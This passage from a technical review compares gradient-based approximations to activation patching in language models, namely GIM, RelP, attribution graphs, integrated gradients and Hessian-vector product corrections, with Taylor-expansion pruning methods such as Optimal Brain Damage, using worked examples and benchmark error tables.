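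Halving is wrong if only one factor depends on the component, because the product is then linear in that component and the original estimate was already exact. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse, since one head's output may affect a later query much more than the corresponding key. The halvings also accumulate. A component that writes directly to the output keeps its full score, one that affects the metric only through a later head's values loses half, and one that acts only through that head's queries loses three quarters.

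### How GIM compares with attribution patching

Edin and colleagues used these gradients in the EAP formula and tested the resulting circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks and models. For each of ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, patches the others and measures the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. The score in the table is the area under the curve of recovery against circuit size. Recovering 100% at every size would give a score of 1, and a circuit can score higher by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

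| Method | Average over 11 model–task pairs | Naming the recipient, GPT-2 | Naming the recipient, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, best version | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching of each edge | not available | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

GIM scored higher than EAP and EAP-IG on all 11 pairs. On both Qwen tasks it also did much better than exact patching. A more accurate approximation of exact patching would probably not outperform it by that much. The result fits Edin and colleagues' claim that GIM estimates joint effects, which matter when the benchmark patches thousands of edges at once.

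It also fits a less favourable result in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), where GIM was less accurate than attribution patching at estimating the effects of single attention heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

The benchmark's second score measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, in either direction. GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG on it. Edin and colleagues object that this score ranks edges by absolute value and so penalises a method for finding components with negative effects. But they also suggest that GIM's large lead on the first score partly reflects its ability to tell helpful edges from harmful ones.

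They tested each change by removing it in turn. To save computation, they did this on a related task, scoring the words of the input instead of the edges of the model, and measured how far the model's output fell as they replaced the highest-scoring words. With Llama-3.2 1B on yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the full method scored 0.69. The score fell to 0.36 without the fixed normalisation and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the higher temperature. Results varied for other models and datasets, and removing the higher temperature sometimes improved them. Attention self-repair may be common, but the higher temperature, which GIM uses to address it, seems to contribute the least on this task.

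GIM assumes that whatever changes one attention score will also change the others that could compensate for it, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. When a patch affects only one of the scores, the ordinary gradient is the right measure, and GIM's higher temperature can exaggerate the patch's effect.

### Relevance coefficients instead of gradients

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its changes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers. That method starts with a network's output and divides it among the activations of the layer below, then divides each share again, and so on towards the input. Its rules are designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer.

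Under these rules, an activation's share equals the activation times a *propagation coefficient*. Relevance patching (RelP) puts this coefficient where attribution patching has the gradient:

estimated effect = (contrasting value − clean value) · propagation coefficient.

RelP can get the coefficients from an ordinary backward pass by treating certain quantities as constants, so it needs no more passes than attribution patching. It holds the normalisation divisor constant, as GIM does, and uses the same halving for the products in gated MLP blocks. It also holds the attention weights constant, so the head becomes a fixed weighted sum of values.

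The activation function needs a different rule. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP holds that factor constant, which replaces the slope of the curve at *x* with the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point on the curve. The table compares the two slopes for patches that start from different inputs.

| Change in the neuron's input | Exact change in output | Ordinary gradient | RelP's rule |
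|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
| 2 to 1 | −1.11 | −1.09 | −0.98 |
| −3 to 2 | +1.96 | −0.06 | +0.01 |

The rule is exact when the patch takes the input to zero. For other patches, it can be less accurate than the gradient, and it doesn't help with a neuron that is off on the clean prompt and on in the contrasting one. RelP usually applies the rule in the middle of a long path, where the change in a later neuron's input may be much smaller than in these examples.

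Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs. The model had to name the person who receives something, and the contrasting prompt swapped the two names. They tested eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 7 billion weights, and calculated Pearson correlations with exact patching separately for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were also large for the residual stream, but smaller for attention outputs.

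One badly estimated component with a large effect can greatly lower a Pearson correlation, so the value of 0.006 probably doesn't mean that attribution patching was wrong about every MLP block. The first MLP block is a likely source of the error. In GPT-2 Small, where that block acts almost as a second embedding, attribution patching estimated its effects poorly and RelP estimated them much better.

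A separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M used learned features as the circuit components. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, the path-averaging method behind EAP-IG. It did somewhat better when the components were neurons.

RelP treats attention weights as constant, so it misses effects that pass through them. A query or key affects the output only by changing those weights, so in the earlier example RelP's rule would score the key at exactly 0, compared with −0.020 for attribution patching and an exact change of −0.878. RelP would also miss the effect a component has by directing a later head to a different word. The comparison with exact patching did not include queries or keys. Edin and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier relevance method with constant attention weights, which is why GIM changes the softmax gradient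 instead of removing it.

Unlike attribution patching, RelP also requires choosing rules for each type of model. For a linear layer, for example, one rule leaves the gradient unchanged, another suppresses small contributions and a third favours positive ones.

### Exact answers about an altered model

RelP holds the attention weights, normalisation divisors and activation factors constant. In a model without gated MLP blocks, such as GPT-2, this leaves only additions and multiplications by constants. With the plain rule for linear layers, the altered network is therefore affine in every activation, and RelP's score is the exact effect of patching that network. The score misestimates the effect of patching the real model only to the extent that patching would change the values RelP holds constant.

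The attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025 also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on one prompt. They replace the MLP blocks with a substitute made of learned features, rather than changing the blocks' gradient, and add a correction for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce on that prompt. In the altered model, one feature's direct contribution to the input of a later feature is exactly a fixed weight times the first feature's activation.

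Suppose a feature contributes 3 to a later feature's input and everything else contributes 5, for a total of 8. Removing the first feature from the altered model lowers the input to 5. In the real model, removing it might also reduce the normalisation divisor by a fifth, which would multiply the remaining 5 by 1.25 and leave an input of 6.25. The input would then fall by only 1.75, although the attribution is 3.

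An attribution graph can therefore show what information moved through an attention head, but not why the head attended where it did, because the attention weights are held fixed. The substitute for the MLP blocks adds another possible source of error, since it may respond to a change differently from the original blocks even if its output matches theirs on the original prompt. RelP keeps the real MLP weights, so it needs no substitute, but its scores don't come with interpretable features.

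| Operation | AtP\* | GIM | RelP | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention softmax | exact for the patched query or key, ordinary gradient in later heads | gradient at temperature 2 | weights fixed | weights fixed |
| Normalisation | ordinary gradient | divisor fixed | divisor fixed | divisor fixed |
| MLP activation function | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient | ratio of output to input fixed | learned features replace the block |
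| Product in a gated MLP | ordinary gradient | halved | halved | learned features replace the block |

### Errors near the component and errors further on

Zhang and Wang argue that repairs such as AtP\* and GIM are incomplete because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the operation next to the patched component. They compared the curvature of the whole network's response to changes in single neurons with the curvature of each neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting attribution patching with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

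This is weaker evidence against the repairs than it seems. Zhang and Wang didn't test AtP\* or RelP, and neither corrects a gradient by adding local curvature. GIM and RelP also change the backward pass in every layer, including those after the component. The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe is ½f″(z)δ², where *f* is the activation function and *z* its input. This gives the curvature of the neuron's output. Converting it into an effect on the metric requires multiplying it by the metric's gradient at that output, which varies from neuron to neuron. Leaving out that factor could by itself produce large errors and a low correlation.

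In Zhang and Wang's experiments, a correction based on the whole network's second derivatives reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons patched before the activation function, but by only 2–7% for neurons patched after it. They say the second reduction is small because the response after the activation function is already nearly linear. If so, most of the correctable error came from the activation function, and patching after it, as Kramár and colleagues do, avoids that error without extra computation.

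Their argument is stronger for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream linearly, so there is no neighbouring nonlinearity to recompute, and any error in its estimate must arise in later layers. The same correction reduced the error for heads by 72–90%. AtP\*'s softmax correction can't reduce this error, because it applies only to patched queries and keys.

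## Path integrals and second-order terms

AtP\*, GIM and RelP all take their gradients at a single point, the model's state before the patch. Other methods use more information about how the gradient changes between the old value and the new one. Path methods average gradients taken at several points between the two values. Second-order methods use only the starting point but add a term for how fast the gradient is changing there.

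### Averaging gradients along the way

Write φ(t) = m(a + tδ) for the metric when a component has moved a fraction *t* of the way from its old value to its new one. The exact effect of patching is φ(1) − φ(0), and by the fundamental theorem of calculus

exact effect = ∫₀¹ φ′(t) dt = ∫₀¹ g(a + tδ) · δ dt.

The exact effect is therefore the displacement times the average gradient along the path, whereas the first-order score uses only the gradient at t = 0.

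In the saturated softmax example, a patch moves the score difference from 6 to −2 and changes the attention weight by −0.878, while the estimate from the starting gradient is only −0.020. Splitting the path into four equal steps and taking the gradient at their midpoints, where the differences are 5, 3, 1 and −1, gives slopes of 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Multiplying their average by the displacement of −8 gives −0.890, within about 1% of the exact change.

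The result depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. Gradients at the start of each step (6, 4, 2 and 0) give −0.750, and gradients at the end give −0.955. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error when the points are at one end of each step, and roughly quarters it when they are at the midpoints. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, derive an error bound for points at the end of each step. The bound is proportional to the largest curvature along the path, so doubling that curvature may double the number of steps needed.

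Integrating gradients along a path is inefficient for a single component, because each point on the path requires a forward and a backward pass, whereas one forward pass with the patched activation gives the exact effect. A path is worth computing only if the same gradients can be used for many components.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients (IG) in 2017 to score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image. IG moves all the pixels together from a baseline, often a black image, to their actual values, and scores each pixel by its displacement times its average gradient along the path. The scores add up to the change in the model's output. Choi and colleagues point out that a black baseline makes it hard for a dark pixel to get a high score, because its displacement is small. The low score may be a fair estimate of the effect of blackening the pixel, but it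 doesn't show that the model ignores the pixel.

### Moving one component or moving everything

Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching either activation alone lowers the metric from 1 to 0.

If only A moves, its gradient equals B and stays at 1, so the path integral gives −1, the exact effect. If A and B move together, B has fallen to 1 − t by the time A has moved a fraction *t* of the way. A's average gradient is then ½, so A scores −½, and B does too. The two scores add to −1, the effect of patching both, while the effects of patching each one alone add to −2. The joint path divides a shared effect between the components instead of estimating what each would do alone.

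EAP-IG, a method by Hanna and colleagues, uses a joint path. It blends the embeddings of the clean and contrasting prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. For an edge from *u* to *v*, this average replaces the single gradient at the input of *v* in the EAP formula.

The number of passes depends on the number of blends but not on the number of edges. Zhang and Wang stress that the scores mix a component's own effect with its interactions, because all the components change at once.

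The scores don't necessarily add up exactly to the joint effect either, because the output of a later component usually doesn't change linearly as the embeddings move in a straight line. If *u* squares an input that goes from 0 to 1, its output has moved only a quarter of the way when the input is halfway. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total displacement, which gives too much weight to some parts of the path and too little to others.

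EAP-GP, a 2025 method designed to address saturation, replaces the straight line with a path chosen using gradients. For smooth functions, every path between the same two points gives the same joint effect, so the choice of path changes only how that effect is divided. In the example with A and B, moving A first and then B gives −1 to A and 0 to B. A better path may therefore produce a better circuit without bringing the scores closer to the effects of patching components one at a time.

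Straight paths can also pass through inputs on which the model behaves strangely. Choi and colleagues checked whether the confidence of six image classifiers rose consistently along the path from the baseline to the image, which would give a rank correlation of 1 between position and confidence. The average correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.88 for ordinary IG, and from 0.89 to 0.99 when they optimised the baseline for each image.

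### Optimal Brain Damage and its substitutes for the Hessian

Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) keeps only the diagonal second-order term, so it scores weight *k* by

sₖ = ½ Hₖₖ θₖ².

In practice people rarely use the true Hessian. Laurent and colleagues write it as the sum of two parts, averaged over examples:

H = Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂uⱼ) ∇²uⱼ.

Here *u* contains the network's outputs, *J* contains their derivatives with respect to the weights, and ℓ is the loss. The first part is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. It measures how the loss curves as the outputs change, if the outputs are taken as linear functions of the weights. The second part measures how the outputs curve as the weights change, and the Gauss–Newton approximation drops it.

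For a network with one weight θ, output θ² and training loss ½(θ² − y)², the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature at θ = 1 is 4 for any target y. If y = 1, the network fits perfectly, so the second part is zero and the approximation is exact. If y = 3, the second part is −4 and the true curvature is 0.

The Fisher information, which equals the Gauss–Newton matrix for networks that output probabilities, gives the diagonal without second derivatives. A common shortcut is to calculate its squared gradients with the training labels, which makes a weight's OBD score half the average of its squared first-order scores on single examples. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues interpreted their squared first-order score as an estimate of the Fisher diagonal.

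### Small gains in pruning

In the pruning test by Laurent and colleagues, adding the diagonal Gauss–Newton term to the first-order score slightly reduced the damage to the training loss in all three networks. The reduction was larger than one standard deviation over five runs only in the small digit-recognition network, where the damage fell from 1.17 to 1.05.

Noisy derivatives probably don't explain the small gain. Laurent and colleagues calculated the derivatives from 1,000 random training examples in each round, and using the whole training set made no difference. They also tuned a penalty on deleting large weights, and the comparison uses the best result for each score. They concluded that the linear model, which takes less computation, could replace the quadratic one.

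Molchanov and colleagues compared the first- and second-order expansions channel by channel in an 18-layer residual network. Adding the diagonal of the Hessian raised the rank correlation with exact removal from 0.924 to 0.957 across all layers. For the larger networks they tested on ImageNet, the Hessian needed too much memory, so they used only the first-order score.

The second-order term hardly helped with the gate before batch normalisation. The correlation for the first convolution of each block rose only from 0.275 to 0.376, and the correlation across all layers fell slightly. If the normalisation keeps the metric flat until the channel has almost disappeared, the second derivative at the starting point is close to zero, like the first. A path integral would also miss the drop at the end unless one of its points fell there.

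Second-order terms are also optional in more recent pruning work. In *FAIR-Pruner*, Lin, Hussien and colleagues (2025) rank the units in each layer twice, once to propose units for removal and once to protect those whose removal would change the loss a lot. They use a first-order score for the second ranking because it takes only one backward pass, but report that second-order versions sometimes give better accuracy after pruning.

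### A Hessian-vector product for patching

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term to attribution patching:

estimate = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The program calculates the gradient and keeps the steps of that calculation in memory. It then takes the dot product of the gradient and the displacement δ, and differentiates the result to get the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ. The dot product of Hδ and δ gives the curvature along the patch. Unlike OBD, this method uses the true Hessian, including the interactions between the entries of a head's output vector.

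In the saturation example, the second-order term is −0.079, which changes the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098. This is closer to the exact change of −0.878 but still far from it, because the curvature is also small where the softmax is saturated. For the reverse patch, from −2 to 6, the correction makes the estimate much worse. The first-order estimate is +0.840, close to the exact +0.878, but the second-order term adds 2.56. The resulting estimate of +3.40 is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1.

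To avoid such overshooting, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into *K* equal steps and calculate a new gradient and HVP at the start of each:

estimate = Σₖ [ gₖ·(δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀHₖ(δ/K) ].

With five steps, this gives −0.920 for the original patch and +0.907 for the reverse one. Both are within 5% of the exact change.

Suppose that moving a distance *r* along the path changes the Hessian by at most L₃r, for some constant L₃. Then the remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6 after one correction and at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²) after *K* steps, so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

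L₃ isn't known in advance, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from Hessian-vector products at three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of the head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The failures don't contradict the theorem, since three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest. In GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the median estimate of L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last. Three Hessian-vector products take more computation than running the exact patch, so the bound is useful for studying the method but not for checking a particular score.

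### When the correction saves computation

Correcting each head separately takes more computation than patching it exactly, so the method saves computation only if it handles all components together. Zhang and Wang describe doing this in an appendix. They compute one Hessian-vector product, with all the displacements in the vector, and read each component's share from the result. In Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

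But a shared Hessian-vector product also includes interactions between components. In the example with A and B, the first-order score for patching A alone is −1, which is exact. The shared product adds the interaction with B, which changes the score to −½, the same value the joint path gives. Computing a separate product for each component would leave the score at −1.

The paper's formulas describe separate corrections, but its timings fit the shared version better. Five-step HVP and ten-step IG both take ten backward passes per head by the paper's count. The paper estimates that IG would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on Llama-3.1-8B and describes this as infeasible, yet it reports five-step HVP results for the same model. This difference makes sense only if the two methods share work differently. Exact patching of the model's 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about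 a tenth of the 10,240 backward passes in the IG estimate.

### Results across models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on five families of language models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. The contrasting prompt swaps the two names in the recipient task and replaces one token with a random one in the other two tasks, where the model completes a fact or gives a year later than a stated one. The metric is the log-probability of the correct answer.

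The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recipient | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recipient | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
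| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, year | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fact | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Pythia-410M, fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
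| Gemma-2-9B, fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The paper also reports a drop from 7.4% to 0.6% for Gemma-2-2B on the year task. This result deserves little weight because the paper says elsewhere that the way Gemma splits two-digit numbers makes the task unsuitable.

Zhang and Wang report that one Hessian-vector product cuts the median error over all heads and prompts by 72–90%, from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen. The error for the five most important heads fell less, by 4% to 62% in the cases where it fell at all. The median probably improves more because most heads have small displacements, for which a short Taylor expansion works well.

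For one GPT-2 head, the HVP correction removes part of the error in attribution patching. Patching the head has an exact effect of 0.765 on the recipient task, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

In Pythia-410M on the recipient task, one correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to displacements too large for the expansion, as in the reverse softmax patch. Five steps reduced the error to 18%.

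### Comparison with integrated gradients

With equal computation, five-step HVP and ten-step IG were statistically indistinguishable on seven of nine tasks, and HVP did better on the other two by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. Zhang and Wang also report that on the difficult Pythia task, five-step HVP had an error of 18.0%, against 18.5% for 35-step IG, with less than a third of the computation. But ten-step IG had a lower error than both, at 17.3%, so the comparison doesn't show that HVP saves computation.

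For the same compute, IG has a smaller error bound than HVP if it uses midpoints. Under the same assumption about the Hessian, the error of IG with *S* midpoints is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24S²). IG can take two steps with the compute of one HVP step, which makes its bound a sixteenth of the HVP bound. In the softmax example, where the exact value is −0.878, IG with ten midpoints gives −0.881 and HVP with five steps gives −0.920.

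A more serious problem is that on the fact tasks in the table, IG along a single head's path and multi-step HVP agree closely with each other but remain 32–64% away from the supposedly exact answer. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On the difficult Pythia task, going from 10 to 35 steps slightly increased IG's error. Too few steps can't easily explain these results. The estimates and the exact patches may correspond to slightly different interventions, perhaps because the calculations share work between heads. Whatever the cause, much of the remaining error on these tasks is probably not Taylor error, so higher-order terms wouldn't remove it.

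Zhang and Wang also compared HVP with Integrated Hessians, a method for measuring interactions between features. Integrated Hessians had larger errors than HVP on all nine tasks. They attribute this to the method giving the curvature term a weight of ¼ instead of the ½ in the Taylor expansion.

Circuit tests, which scored each edge separately, gave a similar ranking. On six model–task pairs from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, circuits from five-step HVP recovered more of the model's performance than EAP circuits on all six and more than EAP-IG circuits on five. On the recipient task with GPT-2, HVP scored 2.24, close to exact patching's score in Edin and colleagues' comparison. With Qwen2.5, HVP scored 1.76 on the recipient task and 1.33 on multiple choice. Both HVP and GIM scored higher than exact patching on these two Qwen2.5 tasks.

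### A score for unreliable estimates

The second-order term can serve as a warning even when one doesn't use it as a correction. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|).

Despite the name, a high value means an *unreliable* estimate. Near 0, curvature at the starting point barely affects the forecast. Near 1, the correction is as large as the forecast and could cancel it or double it. They prove that the true error, as a fraction of the first-order estimate, lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where

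α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|),

provided that α is below 1. For larger patches, α may be well above 1, and then the score can be badly wrong.

In the saturation example, R is about 4, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, although the actual error is more than 40 times the estimate. If the patch instead moves the score difference from 0 to 8, attribution patching predicts a change of +2, while the exact change is +0.4997. At the starting point, the softmax curve has a slope of 0.25 but a second derivative of exactly zero, so R is 0. R therefore fails to flag the error, and the HVP correction leaves the impossible estimate unchanged.

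On 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged components did too, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

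The score was much better at detecting bad estimates when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest displacements. The same happened when they excluded the components with the smallest exact effects, but that filter requires running the exact patches first.

The correction also gives the KL divergence a nonzero estimate at the clean run, where its first-order score is always zero. In the earlier example, where a patch changes two answers' probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the exact divergence is 0.37. If the difference between the logits changes linearly, the second-order term gives 0.22.

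### Why second order seems to help patching more than pruning

The difference arises partly because Zhang and Wang report errors in the *size* of an effect, while the pruning studies report rankings or the loss after deleting many weights. Zhang and Wang's correction hardly changed the overall rankings of heads. On six model–task pairs, Kendall's rank correlation with exact patching changed by between −0.001 and +0.015. In Molchanov and colleagues' single-channel test, the second-order term closed 43% of the gap between the first-order correlation and a perfect one. Judged by rankings of single components, the second-order term helped pruning at least as much as Zhang and Wang's correction helped patching.

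The replacement value doesn't explain the difference. Pruning replaces components with zero, and when Zhang and Wang did the same to head outputs, the Hessian-vector product (HVP) still cut the median error by 50–88%.

A better explanation, though no study has tested it directly, is that the two fields often use different parts of the Hessian. The Gauss–Newton approximation in Laurent and colleagues' experiments drops the curvature of the network itself. If the metric is a single logit, the part it keeps is zero because a logit is linear in the outputs, so a Gauss–Newton correction would do nothing. Yet of the five metrics that Zhang and Wang compared on neurons in Pythia-410M, the raw logit gave the largest improvement, with error falling from 33.3% to 9.4%. The network's curvature, which pruning researchers usually discard, can therefore matter a great deal in patching.

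Component size probably matters too. The curvature along a head's displacement includes interactions among all the entries of its output vector. A diagonal pruning term treats each weight as if it changed alone, even when the procedure deletes more than 95% of the weights. Recalculating the gradient after each round captures some of the interactions that the diagonal term omits, which may be why the linear model did so well over 140 rounds.

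### Local fixes and downstream curvature

AtP\*'s success with a local softmax correction is compatible with Zhang and Wang's finding that local curvature doesn't predict the error, because AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly instead of using its curvature. In the saturation example, a second-order expansion of the softmax gives −0.098, while recomputing it gives −0.878.

The studies also patched different components. AtP\* corrects the scores of queries and keys, whereas Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of heads. They also tested their own reimplementation of AtP\*, which reduced the median head error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while HVP reduced it to 1.0%. But they describe their version as changing the softmax's backward pass and suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes", which doesn't match Kramár and colleagues' procedure. The test is therefore weak evidence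 about AtP\* itself, though it suggests that later softmaxes contribute to the error for head outputs.

For neurons, most of the error is local, as the large difference between the two sides of the activation function shows.

| Component | Model | Attribution patching, median error | With one HVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, before activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
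| Neuron, before activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neuron, after activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention head output | GPT-2 | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| MLP block output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

Taking the gradient after the activation function reduces the error more than using a Hessian-vector product before it. In the comparison of metrics, the 33.3% error in the raw logit must also come mostly from the activation function, because the comparison used neurons in the model's last layer, which are followed only by the final normalisation and the conversion to logits.

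Local and network curvature can still have a low correlation, because the network's curvature also depends on the metric's gradient. If *z* is a neuron's input and a = f(z) is its output, then

d²m/dz² = (dm/da) · f″(z) + (d²m/da²) · f′(z)².

The first term comes from the activation function and the second from the rest of the network. If the rest of the network is linear, the second term is zero. Two neurons with the same local curvature of 0.5 but metric gradients of 0.1 and −3 would then have total curvatures of 0.05 and −1.5.

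The output of an MLP block, like that of an attention head, is added to the residual stream, so the error in attribution patching's estimate for it must come from later layers. In Qwen, the median error for these outputs is 45.6%, and a correction using one Hessian-vector product removes about two thirds of it.

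## Removing many components at once

Most of the estimates so far are for removing one component from an otherwise intact network. But pruning deletes thousands or millions of weights, and the usual test of a circuit patches everything outside it. The joint effect can be far from the sum of the individual effects, even if each of those is measured exactly.

### Two components that back each other up

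Suppose a metric depends on two components through

M = a + b − ab,

and both equal 1 on the clean prompt, so M is 1. Setting either component to 0 leaves M at 1, because the other one is enough. Setting both to 0 lowers M to 0.

The slope with respect to *a* is 1 − b, which is 0 when *b* is 1, and the slope with respect to *b* is 0 for the same reason. Both first-order scores are therefore 0. They are also correct, since neither removal has any effect by itself. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are 0 as well, and only the two off-diagonal entries, both −1, reveal the backup. With a displacement of −1 for each component, the second-order term is

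½ × 2 × (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1,

which is exactly the joint effect.

For a single component, exact patching, a path integral and OBD's diagonal term all give 0 here. A joint path and a shared Hessian-vector product do better because they move all the components together, and both give each component −½. This mixes the components' effects, which distorts estimates of single removals but helps in choosing a set of components to remove.

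The estimate also depends on where the slopes are taken. If *a* and *b* are both 0 on the contrasting prompt, both slopes there are 1, so estimating the effect of restoring either clean value, as in Nanda's version of attribution patching, would identify both. For the product *ab*, the slopes are instead 1 at the clean values and 0 at the contrasting ones. Estimating in both directions would identify both kinds of pair and require one extra backward pass.

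### Correlated weights and filters

OBD ignores the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, so its estimate for a set of weights is the sum of their scores. Suppose two weights both equal 1 at a minimum of the loss, and their Hessian has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9. OBD scores each weight at 0.5 and predicts that deleting both will raise the loss by 1. The quadratic model with the full Hessian gives an increase of ½(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9. If the weights were 1 and −1 instead, their effects would mostly cancel, and deleting both would raise the loss by only 0.1 under the same model.

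Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 successor to OBD, uses the off-diagonal entries to limit the increase in loss. After deleting a weight, it adjusts the remaining weights to minimize the quadratic model of the loss. In the example with two weights of 1, it would delete one and raise the other to 1.9, which increases the estimated loss by 0.095 instead of 0.5. This requires the inverse of the Hessian, which later versions approximate. Because the method changes the remaining weights, it is of little use for explaining the original network.

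Removing whole filters from an image network raises a related problem. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) point out in *OrthoReg* that many methods score a group of filters by squaring each filter's first-order score and adding up the squares. Squaring the group's total gives a different answer. If ten filters each have a first-order score of 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, but the square of the total is 1. If five of the scores were −0.1 instead, the squares would still add up to 0.1, but the square of the total would be 0.

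This difference comes from squaring the scores, although the paper attributes it to correlation between filters. The difference disappears if one adds the signed scores instead. It is also separate from the backup problem, where every first-order score is zero and so is every product of two scores.

To measure how unreliable the sums are, Lubana and colleagues deleted random groups containing 10% to 40% of the filters in VGG-13, an image network. Across 100 trials, they compared the summed scores with the squared change in the loss. The correlation fell to almost zero as the groups grew. It stayed high in a version of the network they had retrained with a penalty pushing the filters in each layer to have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another.

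Their derivation doesn't fully explain the improvement, because two perpendicular filters can both have large first-order scores, which makes the product of those scores large too. In practice, though, they pruned a 34-layer residual network by 84% in three rounds without losing accuracy, whereas removing 2% of the filters per round would have taken 42 rounds.

### Remove a little, rescore, repeat

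The more common remedy, which needs no special training, is to remove a few components, recalculate the scores in the remaining network, and repeat. In the backup example, deleting *a* changes the slope for *b* from 0 to 1. The estimated effect of deleting *b* is now −1, so *b* stays, although which of the two survives is a matter of chance.

When the loss is quadratic and weights are deleted one at a time, rescoring after each deletion accounts for every off-diagonal Hessian term, because each new gradient reflects all the earlier deletions. The first-order estimates still omit ½Hₖₖθₖ² for each weight, because each weight goes from its old value to zero in a single step however many rounds there are. Adding this diagonal second-order term at each step would make the total exact. In practice, each round deletes many weights at once, and the interactions within a round remain uncorrected.

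Laurent and colleagues varied the number of rounds from 1 to 140 in their pruning test. Using more rounds greatly reduced the damage to the training loss for all three Taylor scores. With a single round and no other safeguard, OBD diverged in all five runs. Laurent and colleagues say researchers usually overlook the number of rounds, and they mention two second-order methods from 2019 that used only six. Magnitude pruning gives the same result for any number of rounds, because deleting one weight doesn't change the size of another.

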